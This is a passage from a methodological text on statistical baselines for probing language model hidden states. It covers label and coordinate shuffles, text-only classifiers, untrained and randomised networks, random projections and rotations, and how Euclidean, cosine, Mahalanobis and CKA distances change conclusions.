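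Shape statistics that compare directions need a different kind of shuffle. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied how people and GPT models tell human answers from machine-written ones. They described each answer by 12 features, such as length and typos, and gave the features three sets of weights. The first set showed how well each feature predicted the true source, the second how well it predicted a judge's choices, and the third how judges explained those choices. They checked whether two sets emphasised the same features by taking the cosine between the absolute values of their weights.

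This cosine cannot be negative, so zero is again the wrong baseline. For 12 unrelated, normally distributed weights, it would average about 0.66. Zhao and colleagues used shuffled labels to find the chance level of their classifiers, but for the cosines they shuffled the order of the features in one of the two sets, which keeps the weights and removes only the match between them. In one comparison, the cosine between the features that human judges said they had used and the features that predicted their choices was 0.536, which was indistinguishable from the shuffled average (p = 0.997).

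*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* applies the same idea to hidden states. The experiment is a game in which a language model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and receives a reward of 25 dollars, 5 dollars or nothing. Two hidden contexts alternate without warning, and each switch reverses the correct answer for every word. In some sessions, after making one mistake following a switch, a model usually answered correctly for the next word it had not yet seen in the new context. It had apparently inferred the switch instead of relearning each word.

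The analysis uses only correct trials and sorts their hidden states into eight conditions by context, response and reward. These conditions can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways, one of which separates the two contexts. For each split, the analysis computes ordinary decoding accuracy and two statistics about how the conditions are arranged.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) measures how accurately a classifier labels conditions left out of its training. With eight conditions split into two groups of four, the classifier trains on three conditions from each group and is tested on the remaining two. CCGP is the average accuracy over all 4 × 4 = 16 choices of test conditions. It is a stricter test than decoding, because with enough dimensions a hyperplane can separate eight compact clusters under almost any split.

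The parallelism score measures whether the conditions on one side differ from those on the other in the same direction. Each one-to-one pairing of the four condition means on one side with the four on the other gives four difference vectors, and the cosines between these vectors are averaged. The score is the highest average across the 24 possible pairings. If context shifts every condition by the same vector, the score is 1.

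The researchers shuffled the labels only for decoding accuracy. For CCGP and parallelism, they shuffled the coordinates within each condition, using the same random order for all of its trials. This keeps the distances between trials in a condition unchanged but moves each condition's cluster to an unrelated position.

Shuffling the labels would be too weak a control for CCGP because it would mix all eight conditions together. A suitable control would keep the conditions as eight distinct clumps and arrange them at random. Both controls give an average CCGP of about 50%, but the spread is wider for randomly arranged clumps, because a classifier tested on a new compact clump tends to get the whole clump right or the whole clump wrong. By a rough calculation for one session with 15 trials per condition, CCGP would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 for randomly arranged clumps and only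 0.06 for shuffled trials. A CCGP of 0.65 would therefore be 2.5 standard deviations above chance when compared with shuffled trials, but less than one when compared with randomly arranged clumps.

The coordinate shuffle has its own weakness, since it may make the baseline too low. According to the study, the shuffle preserves the statistics of each dimension, but it moves each dimension's values to a different dimension. When a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, as they do after the compression to main directions that the pipeline can apply first, the shuffle spreads the large values over many coordinates and so raises the effective dimension. The parallelism score takes the best of 24 pairings, so its chance level is above zero, and that level falls as the effective dimension rises. Unrelated clumps would score roughly 0.3 with an effective dimension of 5 and less than 0.1 with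 one of 100.

A useful second comparison keeps the eight means fixed and ranks the context split among all 35 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. This amounts to giving random labels to whole conditions. It preserves the covariance of the means, but the p-value can't fall below 1/35, or about 0.03.

In the study's main comparison, CCGP for context was 0.090 higher and parallelism 0.081 higher in sessions with inference than in sessions without it, measured while the model was processing a word. To test such differences, the study shuffled the labels "inference present" and "inference absent" among sessions 10,000 times and corrected for the 35 splits. Treating the session as the unit is right because trials within a session are related.

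But the sessions are also grouped by model, with 30 from each of 11 models. Larger models showed inference more often, and their hidden states tended to have clearer context geometry. Shuffling labels across models could therefore make a difference between large and small models look like an effect of inference. Shuffling within each model would prevent this, although models whose sessions all fell into one group would then contribute nothing. Another experiment in the study rules out model size as an explanation by comparing the same models before and after training on the game. Parallelism for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666.

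## Untrained networks and surface-text baselines: what shuffled labels cannot rule out

Suppose the researcher's true statements average 30 characters and her false ones 40, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group (the numbers are invented). A rule that calls every statement over 35 characters false would be right 89% of the time. Her probe labelled 54 of 60 held-out statements correctly, or 90%, so it may have detected only length. The hidden state at the final full stop could easily reflect length, because the full stop comes later in longer statements.

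Her probe would still pass the label-permutation test, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to length along with everything else. Vocabulary can mislead her in the same way. If she wrote the false statements by swapping in distant countries, "Mongolia" might appear only in false ones.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), probes on 22 language models predicted how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, on a four-level scale. Their median AUROC was 0.718, against 0.448 with shuffled labels. But the signal was largely lexical, and it did not transfer to new topics or other grading systems. Nearly all the claims with the weakest evidence came from a single database, so a probe could do well by recognising that database's style. The smallest model gave the best decoding, which is more consistent with a signal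 in the wording than with a sophisticated grasp of evidence.

### Holding length and vocabulary fixed

A more careful shuffle can catch a confound that the researcher already suspects. She sorts her statements into narrow bins by length and shuffles the labels only within each bin. Long statements remain mostly false, so a probe that detects length would still score about 89% on the shuffled labels, and her 90% would not be unusual. However, bins in which every statement has the same label contribute nothing to the test.

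*Learning to Read Out* (2026) used this design to study how word categories emerge during the training of a small language model, Pythia-160M. It shuffled labels among tokens that matched in frequency, length, vector length and type, such as lowercase words or digits. It also trained a probe on those features alone. The study ran 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048.

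Another option is to compare examples of equal length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether sentence embeddings reflect how many separate propositions a text contains. CPIDR, an established rule-based counter, scored only 0.416 on pairs of exactly equal length, below the chance level of 0.5. The probes on embeddings still had partial correlations of at least 0.317 with the number of propositions after the study removed the effect of length.

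Tayebi Arasteh similarly controlled for vocabulary by pairing claims that had different grades but nearly the same words. A classifier that only counts words can't order such pairs better than chance. If a probe can, the model's hidden states must carry more than vocabulary.

### Classifiers that see only the text

A researcher who doesn't know which surface feature to suspect can train a classifier on simple features of the text and compare it with the probe on the same held-out examples. These features are usually counts of words or short character sequences (n-grams), often weighted to emphasise rare ones (TF-IDF).

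Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a classifier the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe covers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 for a probe that does no better than the simple features and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. Garg computed floors for four well-known claims, with these results among others (accuracy, except for New York, where the score is R²):

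| Claim | Floor | Published probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth, trained on cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Othello board, by colour | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, by whose disc it is | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

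Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do well. With a ceiling of 1, the first row gives U = 0.48/0.51 = 0.94. This high score depends on testing the probe on a different kind of statement from those it was trained on. When Garg trained and tested the text classifier on number comparisons alone, it scored 0.97 to 0.99. A statement of the form "x is larger than y" is usually true when x is high, so a classifier can do well without comparing the two numbers, but this rule doesn't help with translations.

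The Othello claim held up in a different form. The model is given only the moves of a game, and the probes try to recover the board. A move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. Garg's floor is a baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips. A linear probe for black and white discs did worse than this baseline, but a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was nearly perfect, which suggests that the model tracks the flips.

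The comparison is uninformative for users' attributes because the conversations came from role-play written to reveal the attribute, so word counts alone predict it almost perfectly. A probe that scores the same as word counts may not rely on the same words, and Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

In other studies, too, the text baseline has cast doubt on some claims but not others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For sentiment it reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method based on hidden states, probably because word counts don't capture the negation in phrases like "not bad". In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on the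 same synthetic conversations as the probe did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

The result depends on how strong the text classifier is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier's AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline trained on fewer labels than the probe would make the probe look better by comparison. A text classifier can also be too strong. Hidden states are computed from the text, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out. A large enough text classifier is itself a language model, and a probe that only matched its score would not be discredited. The baseline therefore has to use features the researcher considers uninteresting, and Garg recommends declaring them before looking at the probe's scores. Where there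 is no obvious choice, Garg suggests a series of progressively richer baselines.

### Why untrained networks do so well

An untrained-network baseline repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random network still receives the text, so its representations can contain any information that is easy to recover from the words.

Consider a network that starts by giving each word v a random vector r_v. If a researcher averages these vectors over a film review, the result is h = Σ f_v r_v, where f_v is the share of the review's words that are v. A linear probe with weights w then computes

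w·h = Σ f_v (w·r_v).

This is a weighted word count in which "awful" has the weight w·r_awful. The network is untrained, but the probe can still learn to give "awful" a negative weight if the vectors have enough coordinates. The equation holds only at the input layer, and it ignores the vectors for word position. Later random layers blur the word counts but don't necessarily erase them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this baseline into a significance test. The test compares the trained network's probe score with the scores of probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the network. The p-value is calculated as it is for label shuffles, so the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper reports three experiments.

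The first predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from BERT's hidden states, averaged over tokens. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the randomised networks, although the trained network's advantage over them increased in later layers.

The second experiment predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

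The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. Here the 100 random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

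That figure of 25 is easy to misread because it measures the gap in standard deviations of the random networks' scores. These scores can vary very little when all the networks process the same places, so even a small improvement can amount to many standard deviations. The spread also doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling a particular set of places.

A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, as the paper points out about the BERT layers that failed for parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained network adds to it. For the same reason, the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. With 1,000 reviews, the test may also have been too weak to detect a modest improvement.

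Beating a random network is not conclusive either, because that network may be a weaker baseline than the text. Garg's character counts predicted the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.61, higher than the 0.45 from Pythia's embeddings. The two studies used different regression methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a network could clearly beat its own randomised copies and do worse than a classifier that uses only the spelling of the names.

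How much to randomise depends on the claim. Replacing all the weights tests whether training made a property easier to decode. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers improve on the embeddings, which is the better test of a claim that a middle layer computes truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Random and trained hidden states can differ greatly in scale, so researchers should tune the probe's penalty separately for each network.

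Untrained networks can also serve as a baseline for claims about individual coordinates. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for coordinates that respond to particular concepts. Its scores were 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844 in three trained models and 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679 in their untrained counterparts. In the untrained Mistral model, 11 of 175 candidates passed the paper's threshold of 0.75. Each model was randomised only once, so the results don't show how much the untrained scores vary.

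The researcher can check her skewness gap in the same way. If a few false statements are unusually long, they may lie far from the group's mean even in an untrained network. The gap would look significant when compared with shuffled labels, but if an untrained network had a similar gap, that would suggest the gap comes from the text.

### Random vectors and random projections

Some studies replace the hidden states with random vectors instead of randomising the network. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) draws a random vector for each token, trains a probe on these vectors, and subtracts its score from that of the probe trained on the real hidden states. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) also uses random vectors, and gives them the same variance as BERT's embeddings.

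If every example gets its own independent random vector, the vectors contain no information about the text. Probes can then learn only how common each label is, so the control tests much the same thing as a label shuffle and cannot detect a shortcut through length or vocabulary. If each word keeps the same random vector wherever it occurs, the probe can recognise words, and the control becomes a text baseline like the one in the equation above. Reports of such controls should therefore specify whether repeated words share a vector.

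A random projection keeps information from the real hidden states. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used one alongside shuffled labels and a text baseline, which makes the three easy to compare. They gave language models stories in which someone comes to harm, and asked how responsible or blameworthy a character was. Linear probes then predicted five properties of the character's situation, such as whether the action was intentional and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. For the stories built from templates, they always tested the probes on a type of scenario that was missing from the training set.

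Balanced accuracy for intention and duty approached 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. The three controls gave different results:

- With shuffled training labels, accuracy stayed near 50% in all five models.
- With the hidden states projected to 64 random dimensions, accuracy was generally lower than with the full hidden states.
- With TF-IDF features of the story, accuracy was lower than the probe's at most layers in the three largest models. The paper doesn't report this advantage for the two smallest, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

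For the projection, Yu and colleagues multiplied each hidden state by a random matrix with 64 columns, whose entries had variance 1/64. This preserves squared distances on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/64), or about 18%. Groups that are far apart in the full space usually remain apart, so a probe on the projection can score well above chance. Yu and colleagues therefore call it "a compression comparison, not a label-independent chance baseline". If a probe on the full hidden states scores higher, the projection has lost some relevant information, but that information may still come from the surface of the text. A high score after projection is not evidence against the original claim.

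The text baseline is therefore the most informative of the three, but its TF-IDF features came from the story alone, while Yu and colleagues took the hidden states after the model had reasoned in writing, just before it gave its judgement. If the model had just written that the character acted deliberately, a probe could pick this up from the model's own words. A classifier trained on the story and the reasoning together would test for that. Yu and colleagues also probed the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, where the comparison with the story baseline is fairer.

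### Networks trained on random labels

Random labels can also be used earlier, to train the network itself. Large image classifiers can memorise an entire training set with shuffled labels. Such a network has been through the same kind of training as a normal one, but had no real classes to learn. Comparing the two can therefore show whether a geometric measure responds to learning real classes or to training of any kind, which a comparison with an untrained network cannot show.

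Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) made this comparison for InceptionV3, an image classifier, in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the average Euclidean distance between activations from different classes and between activations from the same class. They also tested their own measure, based on which connections contribute strongly for each class.

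| Training of InceptionV3 | Distance between classes | Distance within classes | Path-based separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.6 | 13.4 | 0.008 |
| Random labels | 29.6 | 29.3 | 0.012 |
| Real labels | 15.7 | 15.5 | 0.365 |

The network that had memorised random labels had the largest distance between classes, nearly twice that of the properly trained network. The properly trained network ranked first by a wide margin on the path-based measure, and it also ranked first on a measure based on output probabilities. On a measure based on the average contributions of connections, the untrained network ranked first, the random-label network second and the properly trained network last.

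The within-class distances explain much of the discrepancy. In the random-label network, activations were farther apart both within and between classes. Between-class distances exceeded within-class distances by about 1.7% in the untrained network, 1.1% in the random-label network and 1.2% in the real-label network. By this measure, none of the three networks separated the classes much, and the random-label network no longer has a large lead.

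Dividing by the within-class distance also reverses the ranking of the trained and untrained networks for the two other architectures in the study. For ResNet-50, the between-class distance fell from 21.1 before training to 13.7 after, but its relative excess over the within-class distance rose from 1.9% to 3.2%. For a vision transformer, the between-class distance fell from 30.9 to 24.3, while the excess rose from 10% to 34%. Between-class distances are therefore informative only relative to the spread within classes.

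The main drawback of this control is that it requires a full training run. Khaitan and Banerjee omitted it for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer because they lacked the computing power, and their result for InceptionV3 comes from one network per condition. The control is also hard to apply to language models, which learn to predict text and have no class labels to shuffle.

### Rotating the hidden states

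*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations of the hidden states in its list of possible nulls. They are cheap, but for many claims they can't produce a different result. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity, and replace every hidden state h with Qh. A linear probe with weights w can switch to the weights Qw, and its output does not change:

(Qw)·(Qh) = w·(QᵀQ)h = w·h.

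The probes of Yu and colleagues also have a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. Rotation preserves length, so Qw has the same penalty as w. The best probe for the rotated data is therefore the original probe rotated, and it makes the same predictions. Every rotation gives the same score as the real data, and because ties count against the claim, p is always 1. p is also always 1 for statistics that depend only on Euclidean distances or angles, including the skewness of distances from a group mean.

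Rotation can change accuracy when the analysis treats the coordinates separately, for example by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training can also make accuracy depend on rotation. A small change in accuracy under rotation may then reflect these choices, so it is weak evidence about the representation.

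Random rotation is a useful control for claims about single neurons. In an earlier invented example, true and false statements differed by 1 on a single coordinate, where each group had a standard deviation of 0.1, so that coordinate alone separated the groups almost perfectly. A random rotation spreads the difference over all 4,096 coordinates. The largest gap on any one of them would typically be about 0.06, against a standard deviation of about 1, so no single coordinate would separate the groups well. A linear probe with a rotation-invariant penalty would perform exactly as well as before. If the best single coordinate predicts truth no better before the rotation than after it, the claim that one neuron encodes truth has no support, even if truth can be decoded from the whole layer.

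| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain label shuffle | Hidden states and class sizes | Any link between labels and hidden states | Could chance or overfitting explain the score? |
| Shuffle within bins | The link between labels and the binned feature, such as length | Any further link | Does the score exceed what that feature explains? |
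| Text-only classifier | Chosen surface features | Everything else in the text and network | Do simple features predict the label as well? |
| Fully untrained network | Text and architecture | All learned weights | Did training make the property easier to decode? |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | Learned word vectors | What the later layers learned | Do the later layers add anything? |
| Independent random vectors | Number of coordinates, sometimes variance | All information about the text | Could the probe succeed without any input? |
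| Random projection | Approximate distances | Detail that needs more dimensions | How much survives compression? |
| Network trained on random labels | Architecture, inputs and optimisation | The real classes as a training target | Does the measure respond to any training at all? |
| Random rotation | Distances, angles and linear decodability | The identity of single coordinates | Do individual neurons matter? |

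## Repeating the measurement with other distances

The researcher measured her skewness gap with Euclidean distances. Random rotations can't test that choice, so she has to repeat the measurement with another distance and check whether the gap remains. To interpret the result, she needs to know which properties of the representations affect each distance.

### Four distances and what changes them

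Let x and y be two hidden states, m the mean of all the hidden states in the sample, and Σ their covariance matrix.

- Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖, is the length of the straight line between the two points.
- Cosine distance, 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), is 0 if the two point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- Centred cosine distance is the cosine distance between x − m and y − m.
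- Mahalanobis distance, √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)), is the Euclidean distance after whitening. It measures the difference along each main direction in standard deviations.

The table lists how each distance responds to changes in the hidden states, assuming that the researcher recomputes m and Σ afterwards.

| Change | Euclidean | Cosine | Centred cosine | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
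| Rotate all hidden states together | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all by one positive number | Multiplied by that number | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Add one vector to all | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Apply any invertible linear map A | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

Mahalanobis distance survives the linear map because the map turns the covariance into AΣAᵀ, and

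(x − y)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y).

The accuracy of a linear probe without a penalty is also unaffected, because the probe's weights can compensate as they do for a rotation. The choice of distance therefore doesn't affect the researcher's claim that truth is decodable, but it matters for claims about separation and shape.

Mahalanobis distance requires more hidden states than dimensions, because otherwise the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. This rules it out for 200 statements with 4,096 coordinates each. A researcher could drop the directions in which the sample has no variance, but then every pair of statements would be exactly √(2 × 199), or about 20, apart. The same happens for any n points in general position in d dimensions when n is at most d + 1, so the distances would contain no information. Researchers avoid the problem by estimating Σ from many more hidden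 states or by keeping only the directions with the largest variance. Unlike the full distance, the truncated version can change under an invertible linear map, because the map can change which directions have the largest variance.

### How the order can reverse

Three points in a plane are enough to make the distances disagree. Starting from (1, 0), the distances to the other two are:

| Distance | To (0.6, 0.8) | To (5, 0) |
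| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 0.89 | 4 |
| Cosine | 0.40 | 0 |
| Centred cosine | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 2 | 2 |

The point (0.6, 0.8) is much nearer to (1, 0) than (5, 0) is by Euclidean distance, but farther by cosine distance, because (5, 0) points in the same direction as (1, 0). Centring reverses the order again, because (1, 0) and (5, 0) lie on opposite sides of the mean of the three points, which is about (2.2, 0.27). The tie in the last row comes from having too few points, since three points in two dimensions are always equally far apart after whitening.

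An identity links the first two rows:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ × (cosine distance).

The first term depends only on the lengths. For (5, 0), the first term is 16 and the second is 0, while for (0.6, 0.8), the first is 0 and the second is 0.8. If all the hidden states have the same length, the first term is always 0 and both distances rank all pairs in the same order, so any disagreement between the rankings comes from differences in length.

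### Hidden states get longer with depth

Hidden states tend to get longer as each layer of a transformer adds to them. Heimersheim and Turner reported this growth in 2023, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found it in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, where the distances between nearest neighbours grew in a similar pattern. By the identity above, a layer that doubled every length and kept every angle would double all Euclidean distances.

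*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 measurement study, tracked the distances between prompts from layer to layer for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. Euclidean distances generally increased with depth for all three, which the study attributes mainly to a shared growth in vector length. This growth could easily mislead, because differences between topics became visible only with centred cosine distance.

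If the study had used only meaningful prompts and Euclidean distance, its results might have suggested that the model gradually separates different meanings. The random-token prompts are evidence against that interpretation because they have no meanings to separate.

If all distances grew by the same factor, the skewness gap in the invented example would not change, but the gap between the group means would grow by that factor. She should therefore divide the gap between the means by the spread within the groups before comparing layers.

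### Shared directions and dominant coordinates

Cosine distance has its own problem, anisotropy. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath proposed removing a few dominant directions from word vectors to make them more isotropic. In 2019 Gao and colleagues described a related problem in models that generate text, and Ethayarajh found that the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so two unrelated hidden states can have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

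Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each hidden state as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Let ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖², the ratio of the noise's expected squared length to that of μ. Two unrelated hidden states then have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.9 when ρ is 1/9. Subtracting the mean removes μ and reduces the expected similarity to about 0.

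Averaging over tokens makes matters worse, because it shrinks the noise and leaves μ untouched. For the averages of two unrelated texts with m and n tokens,

expected cosine similarity ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)).

With ρ = 1, the similarity is 0.5 for single tokens, 0.91 for texts of 10 tokens, and 0.99 for texts of 100 tokens. So longer texts look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

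Mitra and Kumar tested for this effect in four models trained on code, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had claimed that such models represent other languages in a Python-like way. The ratio between the shortest and longest solution, in tokens, explained 52% to 75% of the variation between problems in how close Python appeared to the other languages. Adding measures of the programs' structure and shared vocabulary explained almost no further variation. In their model of the noise, centring would remove the effect of length, so centred cosine is an obvious first check.

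However, centring can remove the property being studied. Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, took 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens and computed the average cosine distance between final-layer hidden states. The average was larger for texts that the model predicted well, in several model families and kinds of text. The average cosine similarity of a set of vectors equals the squared length of the mean of their unit vectors, apart from a small correction for comparing points with themselves. This "dispersion" is therefore lower when the hidden states share a direction more strongly. Centring would remove most of that shared direction and push the average distance towards 1 for every group of texts, so a null result with centred cosine would not refute the claim.

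Large individual coordinates can have the same effect as a shared direction. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is always close to 500 and the others vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated hidden states then have a cosine similarity of about 250,000/254,095, or 0.98. Centring fixes this because the large coordinate barely varies. If that coordinate switched between −500 and 500, centring would not help, and every cosine similarity would be close to 1 or −1.

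*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) may report such a case. Jeong computed a vector for each of 21 emotions in twelve models and correlated the models' tables of cosine distances. Among five model families, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, correlated with every other model at only about 0.20. Jeong concludes that cosine comparisons are unreliable at such extreme anisotropy, and notes that linearly rescaling the distances can't help because it doesn't change the correlations.

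Jeong had already subtracted the mean over the emotions, so a shared direction alone doesn't explain the low correlations. A dominant direction along which the emotions differ could explain them, because centring wouldn't remove it. Alternatively, this model may really arrange emotions differently. Whitening the hidden states before computing the distances would help to distinguish these explanations.

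### What whitening changes

Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, applied several distances to the same hidden states and got contradictory orderings. The data were 1,200 sentences in five languages, covering 40 properties (such as "hot") from 10 domains. Some sentences were translations of each other, and others expressed the same property in different words.

With plain cosine distance, the sentences grouped mainly by language. Godoy Ortiz then removed the directions with the largest variance, five in three models and eight in the fourth. After that, sentences about the same property were closest, followed by those from the same domain and then those from different domains. When hidden states were averaged over tokens, this order held without overlap at 19% to 76% of layers, depending on the model. Before the removal, it held at only two layers of one model and at no layers of the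 other three.

A truncated Mahalanobis distance gave a different order at 84% to 100% of layers. Translations were again closest, but sentences that expressed the same property in different words were the farthest apart, even farther than sentences from unrelated domains. Godoy Ortiz explains that whitening shrinks the high-variance directions that separate topics and stretches the low-variance directions in which wordings differ.

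The strange part of this order is less certain than the rest. When Godoy Ortiz estimated the covariance from different properties or domains, translations remained closest in all 92 configurations, but the full order held in only 41. The freely worded sentences may also lie far from the centre after whitening, which would put pairs of them far apart whatever they mean. Comparing pairs of freely worded sentences that have the same property with pairs that have different properties would test for this.

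A translation-matching test provides some evidence that the removed directions obscured meaning. For each sentence, Godoy Ortiz looked for the nearest neighbour among 40 candidates in another language. Guessing would find the right property 2.5% of the time. Halfway through the Llama model, removing the dominant directions raised the success rate from 22.5% to 60.8%. This result supports using the cleaned cosine distance to compare properties across languages, but it doesn't show that this distance is right for other questions.

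Whitening can also amplify differences that were too small to measure. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, studied three kinds of failure in GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters: drifting when the prompt gives little context, settling on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt, and failing when the prompt asks for something outside the model's knowledge, such as an invented scientific term. Before whitening, each hidden state's cosine similarity to the nearest of 40 cluster centres was about 0.993.

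Korun whitened the hidden states by estimating their mean and main directions from 40 separate prompts, keeping the first 256 of 768 directions, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The average similarities became 0.172 for drifting, 0.180 for wrong meanings and 0.168 for gaps in knowledge, which is the order Korun's theory predicts. Korun generated new text 20 times from the same 30 prompts per type. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between wrong meanings and gaps in knowledge was significant in 8 of the 20 runs, and the difference between drifting and wrong meanings in 3.

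Another whitened measure, the entropy of the similarities to the 40 clusters, distinguished drifting from gaps in knowledge in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 1 with 30. The smaller experiment had looked reliable because the difference pointed the same way in all 20 runs. But every run used the same prompts, so this agreement did not show whether the difference would hold for other prompts. The surviving result also pointed the same way in all 20 runs, and it needs to be tested on new prompts for the same reason. It also needs a text baseline, because prompts with invented technical terms differ from the others in vocabulary.

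Whitening also discards information. Korun found small differences in the average length of the raw hidden states, from 238.0 for gaps in knowledge to 244.7 for drifting, and these largely disappeared after whitening. Whitening may therefore remove the evidence for a claim about length.

### Similarity between two networks

Distances between hidden states from different networks have no direct meaning, because the networks may have different widths and their coordinates don't correspond. Similarity scores avoid this by comparing the relations between inputs within each network. Let X and Y be the two networks' tables of hidden states for the same n inputs, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

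CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals the cosine similarity between two lists, each containing the dot products of all pairs of inputs in one network. CKA is 1 when the lists are proportional.

Rotating X or multiplying it by a number leaves CKA unchanged, but other invertible linear maps can change it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) states this and contrasts CKA with canonical correlation analysis, which is invariant to all such maps. If one direction of X were stretched enough, CKA would depend almost entirely on that direction.

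If the hidden states of two unrelated networks are normally distributed with the same effective dimension d_eff, their expected CKA is approximately

d_eff / (d_eff + n).

For isotropic hidden states of width 4,096 and 200 inputs, this is 0.95. With the effective dimension of 48 from the earlier invented example, it is 0.19. The baseline for neighbour overlap does not depend on width.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by permutation. They shuffle the inputs in one network, so that each image, for example, is matched with the wrong caption, and recompute the score many times. They take the 95th percentile, τ, of the shuffled scores together with the real one, and define

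calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the result is negative. In an invented case, a raw CKA of 0.85 with τ = 0.80 becomes 0.25. When they report the best match over all pairs of layers, they also take the best match in every shuffle.

They applied this calibration to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that networks converge, using 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between the pair's CKA and the language model's performance was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

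A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances also showed no alignment after calibration. The networks therefore seem to be becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Their results leave the evidence for global convergence weak but do not rule it out, since a correlation of 0.45 remains.

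The baseline also affects Mitra and Kumar's comparison. When they replaced the cosine of averages with CKA on individual tokens that both texts contained, the standardised coefficient relating length to Python's closeness in CodeLlama-7B changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They attribute this partly to CKA being unaffected by any invertible linear map, but CKA doesn't have this property. A better explanation is that CKA subtracts the mean and doesn't average over tokens. They also changed which tokens they compared, so the change of distance may not explain the whole difference.

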